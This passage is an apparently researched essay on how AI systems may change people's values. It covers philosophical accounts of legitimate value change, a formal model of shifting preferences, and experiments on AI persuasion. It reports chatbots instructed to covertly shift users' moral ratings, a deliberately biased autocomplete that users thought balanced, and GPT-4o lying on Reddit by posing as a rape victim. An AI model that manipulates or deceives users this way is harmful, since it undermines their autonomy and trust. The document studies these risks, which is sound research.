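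In the other debate, Katja Grace suggested that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, that haven't changed much. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. Someone might not mind if a song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as people still like music. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace said that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value, even if they aren't sure what that is.

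Hanson worries mainly that people will prevent change. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed, and that the public did roughly this with nuclear energy. If voters could see each new future clearly, they might block one change after another until progress stopped. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

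Hanson's argument is a good reply to anyone who objects to an AI only because it changes values, but it doesn't show that every change is acceptable. Carlsmith's reconstruction of it in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* depends on the claim that AIs are no more likely than future humans to murder everyone or to create a future with almost no value. Someone who rejects that claim has a particular reason to fear AI, and even someone who accepts it could worry about both AIs and future humans. Hanson himself now worries about ordinary cultural change. The interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* covers his view that humanity has broken the process by which cultures adapt, and that this threatens to end our civilization.

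### AI as a moral teacher

Some philosophers want AI to change people's moral views for the better. *AI Moral Enhancement* describes Giubilini and Savulescu's case for an artificial moral adviser. They argue that people who are tired or short of time overlook relevant facts, judge similar cases differently and give in to bias, and that an AI could take in far more information and help them reach better judgments.

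One kind of adviser would apply principles that the user supplies. For example, it could tell a user who says she cares about animals which of her habits harm them. But *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that such an adviser could become an echo chamber, and asks what it should do if the user's principles are unacceptable. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values keep changing and that people often don't recognize their own values, so an adviser that works from a fixed list would serve them badly.

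An adviser could instead tell people what is right. *Rage against the authority machines* argues that people shouldn't defer to a machine on moral questions, partly because they would then not be playing their part in the moral community. The machine might also be wrong. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports an argument by Klincewicz and Frank that an AI that believes in moral facts, but has no reliable way to discover them, may mistake a bias for a moral fact. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, proposals for such advisers also assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine could have it, and philosophers have yet to examine this properly.

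A third proposal is meant to avoid both problems. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes SocrAI, a chatbot that would teach by asking questions, as Socrates did. If a user said that eating fish is fine because fish feel no pain, it might ask what the evidence is, what he means by pain, and whether he would change his mind if fish did feel it. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* explains that such an assistant would have no ethical position of its own and would aim to improve the user's reasoning instead of telling him which action is right.

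However, a chatbot can ask questions like these while trying to move the user's judgment in a particular direction. Teng and colleagues told theirs to act as an empathetic ethics coach with a neutral position. It received the user's rating of an immoral event on a scale from 1 to 9, then tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. They told it to use questions and comparisons without judging the user, and not to reveal the direction. A user would have had trouble distinguishing this coach from SocrAI. One of the open research questions listed in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) is how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

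### Daniel and Elsa

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, offers a way to distinguish legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones. She argues from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how they change. She concludes that designers should build AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

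To support the first premise, Ammann points out that most people's values change over their lives, and that people often face questions their existing values don't settle. She also draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul writes about experiences that transform a person, such as becoming a parent, and Callard writes about aspiration, in which someone works toward a value they don't yet fully grasp.

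One reader objected that our real values are the ones we would never want to change, and that only our ideas about how to achieve them should change. But the reader conceded that people are confused about which of their values are basic. Nobody has a reliable list of the basic values, so a designer can't protect those and let the AI influence the rest.

The second premise is the most important. For Ammann, whether a change of values is "legitimate" depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, even if its policies are poor. Asking whether the new values are better doesn't help much, since the answer may depend on whether we judge by the person's old values or their new ones.

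Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend has taken him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but most people would say only Elsa's change was a wrong.

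Ammann thinks Daniel's and Elsa's cases differ mainly in how much control each person had over the process, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but after that the cult exploited her psychology.

Ammann also describes Finley, who gets hooked on jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and the system was serving its company's interests. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. In the red stripes example, a designer who asks an AI to teach her about striped art because she suspects she is missing something is like Daniel. Someone who acquires the taste from faint stripes in thousands of pictures is more like Finley, and may have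 had even less control, since he never noticed anything he could have stopped.

The third premise needs the least argument. If schools, friends and advertising can affect how people's values change, then so can an AI that teaches, advises and entertains them. The size of the effect is an empirical question.

### Values that nobody chose

People often take on a group's values without choosing to. One reader of Ammann's essays said that newcomers at first pretend to share the group's values, but other people notice insincerity, so it is easier to come to hold the values sincerely. The reader thought this was fine, and added that cults are a poor example because they keep very few of their recruits. If Ammann's test condemned every value that a person hadn't chosen, it would condemn most of the values people have, including those they learned from their parents.

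But the test is how much control the person had over the process, not whether she chose each value, and control is a matter of degree. Someone who picks up her colleagues' obsession with punctuality can still see her old friends, notice that she has changed, and look for another job. If most recruits leave cults, even cult members often keep some of this control. An AI might leave people with less. If the same assistant advises this employee, her colleagues and her old friends, their values may all change together, and she may never meet anyone different enough to make her notice.

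Children are a harder case, because a small child can't leave the family or judge what it teaches. Perhaps parents act legitimately if they leave the child able to disagree with them later, but this standard is weaker than the one Daniel meets. Ammann calls her account a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

A person can also choose every step freely and still end up with terrible values. The same reader mentioned an offer of $1 million to take a pill that makes a person slightly more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. The result would pass a test based only on whether each step was voluntary.

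Ammann's test also rules out some changes that seem good. Pressing a button that made everyone peaceful would fail the test, unless the button somehow worked through a process that people could control. She accepts this because she thinks giving up the test would risk much worse outcomes.

Researchers already apply criteria similar to Ammann's. When *Who's in Charge?* classifies real conversations, it doesn't count a change as distortion if the AI helped the user articulate values they already held, or if the user adjusted a moral view after learning that it rested on a factual mistake. It also excludes users who engaged with the AI's view but formed their own conclusions.

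### Preventing people from changing

Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is also a harm, so an AI could do harm by keeping everyone's values exactly as they were. If Daniel's assistant had recommended only music he already liked, it would have kept him away from jazz after the first concert, and he would never have found out what he was missing.

She supports this with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should keep the freedom to change their minds. She also argues that people designing a society without knowing what position they would have in it would want everyone to have this freedom.

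An AI could take away some of this freedom without opposing any particular change. Ammann builds on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. People's values direct their attention, and once they express a value as a number, they tend to stop noticing whatever the number leaves out. A school that concentrates on grades may lose sight of curiosity and wisdom. Ammann gives the example of a firm that uses AI to screen job applications. A human reviewer might realize halfway through the pile that the firm needs a different sort of person. An AI that applies the original criteria more strictly would reject the applications from which the firm could have learned this.

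Ammann doesn't want people to stop measuring things, since grades let people compare students across very different subjects. She thinks an AI might help people develop their values, but considers exploitation the more imminent threat.

### Which self should judge?

Ammann's test is about how a change happens. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's wishes an AI should serve when those wishes change. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each outcome. In their model, the reward function can change, including through the AI's actions.

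At each step, the world is in a state s, the person is in a cognitive state θ (theta), and the AI takes an action a. The probabilities of what comes next depend on all three:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a), which is the score a person in that state of mind would give the action. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so not every change in θ is a change of values.

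The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could reach. Derek, the reluctant poet, is in one. Suppose an AI advises him for three years, and he is a poet in exactly the years when it encourages him. When he isn't a poet, he longs to be one and gives 10 points to each year spent as a poet, but when he is a poet, he gives each of those years −10. Either way, he gives 0 to any other year. The −10 is the paper's figure, and the rest is simplified.

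There are at least three ways to score the AI's advice:

- by the initial self: add up R_θ₀(s, a), where θ₀ is Derek's state of mind at the start
- by the final self: add up R_θ_end(s, a), where θ_end is his state of mind at the end
- by each year's self: add up R_θ_t(s, a), where θ_t is his state of mind in that year

| Advice | Initial self | Final self | Each year's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | **0** |
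| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | **20** | −20 |
| Encourage him for all three years | **30** | −30 | −30 |

What the AI should do depends on which standard we use. The initial Derek wants three years of poetry, so by his values the AI should keep encouraging him, although he will be miserable throughout. By the final Derek's values, the AI should encourage him for two years and then stop. Derek then gives up poetry, starts longing for it again, and looks back fondly on two years that he hated. This plan ranks highest by the second standard because the AI chooses which Derek does the judging. If each year's Derek judges his own year, the AI should never encourage him.

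The last standard seems the kindest here, but over a long enough period it favours having an AI show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but comes to like.

### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues try their eight objectives on several examples. In one, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but exercise would give her energy, and then she would want the nudges, even for times when she is tired. The table shows what an AI with each objective would do for Bob, Derek and Diana.

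| Whose judgment the AI serves | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moment's self | convert | leave alone | nudge |
| The final self | convert | encourage, then stop | nudge |
| The initial self | leave alone | encourage | leave alone |
| The selves the person would have had without the AI | leave alone | encourage | leave alone |
| The present self, looking only one step ahead | leave alone | encourage | leave alone |
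| One self that the designer picks | depends on the pick | depends on the pick | depends on the pick |
| Each moment's self, but the AI may not alter how the person changes | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| Every possible self, none of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |

Of the objectives that give a definite answer, only the last two influence neither Bob nor Derek, and they also leave Diana on the couch. The others influence Bob or Derek in ways the paper describes as undesirable. Picking one self works only if the designer picks well, and a good choice for Bob may not suit someone else.

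The last objective is the paper's own proposal. It allows a way of acting π only if, for every θ the person could reach,

expected score of π under R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R_θ

It then rules out any remaining option if another is better for some self and worse for none. This permits influence only if all of the person's possible selves accept it. Encouraging Derek fails because the Derek who hates poetry would be worse off.

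Even unanimous approval can leave doubts about the AI's methods. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always falls one unit short of his target. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and so drink two. This passes the paper's strictest test, but Carroll and colleagues aren't sure it is acceptable.

*Constructive Alignment* criticizes this objective because doing nothing always satisfies it, so an AI that followed it would often do nothing. The paper proposes that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments. Another caps how much the person would regret the outcome, judged by their state of mind at the end. This second limit has the same weakness as relying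 on the final self's judgment, because someone who is content with their new values won't regret the change. The proposal therefore also has to limit manipulation, which has no agreed definition.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on people's scores could get every case right. Bob and Diana, for example, have the same scores. Before the AI acts, each gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to the AI's action. Afterwards, each gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to the action. An objective based only on these scores would have to treat Bob and Diana the same way, but many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

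Ammann's test could distinguish the two cases using facts that the numbers don't include. Perhaps Diana signed up for the nudges and can switch them off, while Bob never knew that anyone was choosing his videos. If neither had agreed to anything, the test might count against the nudges too. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can also score the change from one self to another, which would let Diana approve of becoming more energetic and Bob object to his conversion.

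### What "the AI made things worse" means

Suppose that the AI encourages Derek for all three years, and a newspaper reports that it made his life worse. The final Derek agrees and rates those years −30, while the initial Derek disagrees and rates them 30. They can disagree in this way even if they agree on every fact about what happened. Claims that the AI made things better or worse therefore have no fixed meaning until we choose a standard.

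Developers often choose a standard without saying so. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a recommender system on clicks is similar to serving the values a user has at each moment, because the user's clicks reflect their state of mind at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies is similar to serving the values they end up with, because a reply may have influenced the person who rates it. A company that surveys its users after a year and counts their contentment as success is also using the values they ended up with.

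Serving the initial self also has practical drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start and then sticks to them. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought on the first day, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A critic who used the patient's later self as the standard would say the therapy had failed, while the developer could accurately reply that the chatbot had done what the patient asked for.

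Evaluators could partly address this problem by stating which self their score represents and whether the person's other selves would disagree. They would still need to estimate how the person would have changed without the AI, which is hard in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can behave acceptably without a complete theory, because people already manage to help friends whose wishes change. A friend who knew Derek well might suggest that he write poems at weekends and see whether he still wanted to be a poet.

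## Can conversation with an AI change values, and does the change last?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. A few measure moral judgments, and hardly any measure values.

### Opinions on policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

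| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

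The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views changed. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

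It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it. That last effect would be closer to manipulation than to persuasion as defined earlier.

These experiments measured attitudes to policies, not values, and the importance of factual claims suggests that participants mostly changed their beliefs. Someone who hears 37 claims about what a policy would achieve may come to support it because she now expects it to work. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

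In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, which is more than three times as much, though both sums are tiny. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so donors may have learned that their money would help without coming to care more about children.

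*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions, but notes that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the same research for the finding that conversations full of information, which work best for changing attitudes, work less well for prompting political action.

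### What was left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of the 4,055 people in the three policy experiments, 2,782 rated their attitudes again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

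The researchers published a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The remaining effect was small, about a seventh of the original.

One follow-up can't show whether the remaining 1.9 points will last. The effect may have been halving about every three and a half months, in which case it will soon be negligible. Or it may have dropped to about 2 points within a few weeks and stayed there, in which case each conversation has a small but permanent effect. Someone who talks to an AI every day would be affected very differently in the two cases. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

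### Influence without open argument

An AI can also change opinions without arguing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on public issues. Some used an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had programmed to favour one side.

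In the first experiment, on standardized testing in schools, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions moved toward its position. The assistant shifted opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so information can't explain the whole effect. People may infer what they think from what they just wrote, or adjust their opinions to match it. The suggestions may also make one side's arguments come to mind more easily.

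The second experiment used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those measured weeks earlier and again found a shift toward the assistant's side. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

The assistant was biased on purpose, but *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an unplanned by-product. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests demanding courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher,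 with no instruction to favour a side. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57. When the researchers deliberately gave the summaries a liberal slant, the average rose to 3.67, and a conservative slant lowered it to 3.36. All the summaries were factually accurate.

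The difference of 0.1 between Wikipedia and the ordinary AI summaries is small, and it was no longer statistically detectable when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. It is also based on only two historical events. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test this, because each person read the summaries only once.

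### Warnings and resistance

Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither group was influenced any less than people who had received no warning.

A warning may work better when an AI argues openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. In one study, another group read the warning and also learned what the chatbot was trying to do. The researchers found that the intervention offered some protection. Someone arguing with a chatbot can tell which statements come from it and discount them. This is harder with a writing assistant, because its suggestions become part of the person's own essay. The chatbot and writing-assistant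 studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess.

Some people resist persuasion even without being warned about it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of a political stance. The chatbots changed attitudes overall, but people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers drew this last finding from their reading of the conversations and call it exploratory. If it holds up, people whose values are most strongly engaged may be the hardest to persuade.

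### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

Moral judgments are closer to values than opinions on fracking are. Teng and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on them, and claim in their title to have found lasting changes in human moral values. Their 53 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 23. Each rated eight mildly immoral events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One event was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

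After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, this was the ethics coach described earlier, which secretly tried to change their rating. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each event again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the events a third time about two weeks later.

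| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued that the event was worse (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued that the event was less bad (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient, and that the effects lasted and grew. The growth is doubtful because the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction.

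Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, and these ratings changed little. The chatbot had a modest overall effect right after the conversation, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers analyzed the two directions of persuasion separately, they found only one significant change: people the chatbot had pushed to be stricter favored harsher punishment at the follow-up.

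Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But a person can notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation and still like it, so asking participants directly whether they noticed would have given better evidence.

### Drift toward the middle

The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale. (If a rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.) This makes the results hard to interpret, because extreme ratings tend to move toward the average anyway when people rate the same thing again, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 may have been in a severe mood or pictured a particularly hard blow, and might say 7 two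 weeks later without having talked to anyone.

The small-talk events don't solve this problem when the researchers average their ratings. Suppose a participant rates one event 8 and another 2, then rates them 7 and 3 two weeks later. Both ratings have drifted by a point, but their average is still 5, so the control condition looks stable. If the chatbot had discussed those two events, the same drift would have counted as two successes.

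In the simplest model of this drift,

expected later rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

where r is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. If the average is 6 and r is 0.6, first ratings of 3.2 and 7.5 would become about 4.3 and 6.9 with no persuasion at all. The actual ratings after two weeks were 4.7 and 6.8. If r is 0.8, drift would produce only 3.8 and 7.2, which would leave more for the chatbot to explain. Both values of r are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on how stable such ratings are.

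To address this problem, Teng and colleagues' supplementary analysis split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed detectably in the few minutes between the first and second ratings, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to move changed in both directions. So the immediate effect remains after this check, although only narrowly for leniency (p = 0.045).

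The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings in the small-talk group fell significantly, as expected from drift, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the two groups also moved closer together. Suppose the chatbot lowers a rating from 7.5 to 7.0, where it stays. A similar rating in the small-talk group remains at 7.5 that day and drifts to 7.0 over the next two weeks. Both ratings end at 7.0, so the conversation has made no difference by the follow-up, even though the first rating never recovered.

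Teng and colleagues don't report the comparison needed to tell whether the effect lasted, which is between the whole change from the first rating to the last and the change in the matching small-talk ratings. For low ratings, the two conditions didn't differ significantly in the later period, and few participants had such ratings. Some of the effect may well have lasted two weeks, but the published analysis doesn't establish that.

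The experiment could have avoided this difficulty by having the chatbot push some ratings of 7 up toward 9 and others down toward 5, since drift could not have explained both changes. It also needed a chatbot that discussed the event without favouring a direction. Small talk about cats doesn't control for the possibility that thinking about a teacher with a ruler for five minutes makes people's judgments more moderate, even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

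### Whether a rating measures a value

Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. In one of the events participants rated, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly at work. To make people more lenient, the chatbot was instructed to bring up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the consequences could be reversed. A participant might then imagine that the manager's family was threatening to disown him, and lower her rating for that reason while still caring about fairness as much as before.

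This is especially likely because the researchers chose events that people in an earlier survey had rated near the middle of the scale. Ratings of such events can move in either direction, but they also depend most on details that the description leaves out.

A change in a value should also affect more than one judgment. Someone who had come to care less about fairness would probably judge a biased referee more kindly too, and want a lighter punishment for the manager. The participants rated the same eight events each time, so we don't know whether their judgments of similar cases changed. The results on punishment are weak evidence against a change in values, since people pushed toward leniency did not want lighter punishments. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot targeted only the immorality ratings and that punishment is a distinct kind of judgment. That is reasonable, but a narrower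 effect looks less like a change in what people care about.

### Trying to measure values themselves

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) looked at how much people cared about particular features of a choice. The researchers designed a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals. In a round about AI policy, for example, the proposals differ in how they affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. In the third experiment, the players being persuaded used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey.

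OpenAI's model o3 succeeded in 66% of these games, compared with 45% for human persuaders. The researchers calculated that a perfectly consistent player with the same information and the values from the survey would have given in to o3 only 12% of the time and to the human persuaders 4% of the time. They conclude that the persuaders were probably changing how much people cared about the features, as well as what they knew.

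This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In an earlier experiment, the researchers assigned values to the players and paid them for following those values. The gap between real players and the consistent one was almost as large there, at 49 percentage points for o3 compared with 54 when people used their own values, and 34 points for human persuaders compared with 41. Most of the gap must therefore have some other cause. For instance, the consistent player always kept its first choice when two options were equally good.

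The survey was also crude, because the researchers reduced each person's answers to liking, disliking or being indifferent to each feature. That can't represent someone who cares a lot about safety and only slightly about speed. After they excluded unusable games, 146 of 422 remained, and o3 was the persuader in only 41 of those. The researchers cite o3's claim that tight safety controls often hide problems as one example of reframing a person's values. But a person who accepts that claim has changed her belief about what the controls do, and she may value safety as much as before.

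*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this more directly, using a questionnaire that Schwartz developed to measure how important each of 19 values is to a person relative to the others. The 200 American participants read three real dilemmas. After each, they wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a version of the questionnaire.

Participants had help only with the second dilemma. Some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed text that combined points from all three. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. For example, a participant might discuss a job offer in another city that would be better for their career but would mean moving away from a partner.

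People who had talked to any of the three chatbots gave more weight to values concerned with their own interests, and less to values concerned with other people, than those who had read the text. The shift was moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from what Schwartz calls self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone answered without help, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero. Each group had only about 50 people, so a small remaining effect would have been easy to miss.

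Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active while someone makes a particular judgment from the person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years. On this account, the conversation brought some considerations to mind, and they faded when the person turned to something else. The questionnaire recorded a change in values in one sense, but it was closer to a change in attention than to the person coming to value something new.

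A temporary shift in values can still have permanent consequences. If someone accepts the job during the ten minutes when her career seems most important, she will still be living in the other city after her values have returned to normal. The AI has changed her decision without any lasting change in her values.

The chatbots in this experiment were instructed not to promote any values, so the rapid fading doesn't show that an AI couldn't produce a lasting change if it tried. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments, not about AI, that tried to change people's values and generally had small to medium effects. They also mention a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot could presumably lead someone through a similar exercise and repeat it every week.

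### People who use AI for weeks

All of these experiments involved brief contact with an AI, but many people now use one every day for years. A few trials have looked at longer periods. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one. A browser extension blocked the assistants and recorded whether participants complied. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. The researchers measured well-being, social behaviour and work, so the trial gives no direct evidence about values.

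A trial of this kind would also be a poor way to detect lasting changes in values, because it detects only effects that disappear soon after people stop using AI. If two years with a chatbot had changed what someone cares about, the change would survive a two-week break, and the people who gave up AI would look just like those who kept using it. To find lasting effects, researchers would have to start with people who rarely use AI and give it to half of them, chosen at random. That is getting harder as fewer such people remain.

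Records of real conversations cover longer periods, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that they reflect natural use much better than laboratory experiments do. But they aren't designed to show cause and effect. If a user writes more about money over the course of a year, the chatbot may have encouraged this, or the cause may be a change in the user's life, such as having a child.

### The missing experiment

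There is good evidence that conversation with an AI changes opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, and that a small part of the change can last for most of a year. One small study provides reasonable evidence of an immediate effect on moral judgments, but the evidence that the effect lasts two weeks is weak. One good demonstration found a shift in values, but it had almost vanished by the next task, and no study has yet demonstrated a lasting shift.

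The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against lasting change, because nobody has run the experiment most likely to detect it. In that experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to use assistants that stressed different values in ordinary conversation for several months. They would measure people's values before and after this period, and again some months later. They would also test whether people applied the new values to situations they had never discussed with the AI, and whether they acted on them when doing so required a sacrifice.

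An experiment to test this would have to be large. A standard calculation for comparing two groups suggests that an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 1,570 people in each group, before allowing for dropouts. Baseline measurements could reduce that number. The experiment would also raise an ethical problem, because researchers would be trying to change what participants care about and might not be able to reverse the change.

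## Do effects seen in experiments add up across a society?

Researchers pay participants in experiments to read what a chatbot writes, but anyone who wants to persuade the public has to get its attention first. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, the same budget would persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters with AI, which is a real but modest advantage for a technology that can hold a conversation for almost nothing.

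In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AIs are more persuasive than expert humans in experiments, but he finds no sign of this in elections or on social media. He thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a Forethought article, Linch (2026) places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median human and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. The article defines persuasion broadly, including mass campaigns, building relationships and inventing ideologies. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. But if few people have seriously tried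 to persuade the public with AI, we would see little of it even if the AI were very good at it.

In at least one case, AI was very persuasive outside the laboratory. Linch describes a covert study in which Zurich researchers had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, whereas OpenAI's test on similar arguments had put GPT-4o at about the 78th. The AI also lied, for instance by posing as a rape victim. Because the forum's users had asked for arguments, the case fits Simon's view that attention is the bottleneck.

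### Replies to campaign chatbots

Political campaigns usually have to contact people who didn't ask to hear from them. In 2024, a congressional candidate in Ohio tried an AI that phoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. Nearly all hung up within seconds, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. By the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns were using chatbots that converse by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) and Wisconsin Public Radio report how many people answered.

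| Sender | Sent | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
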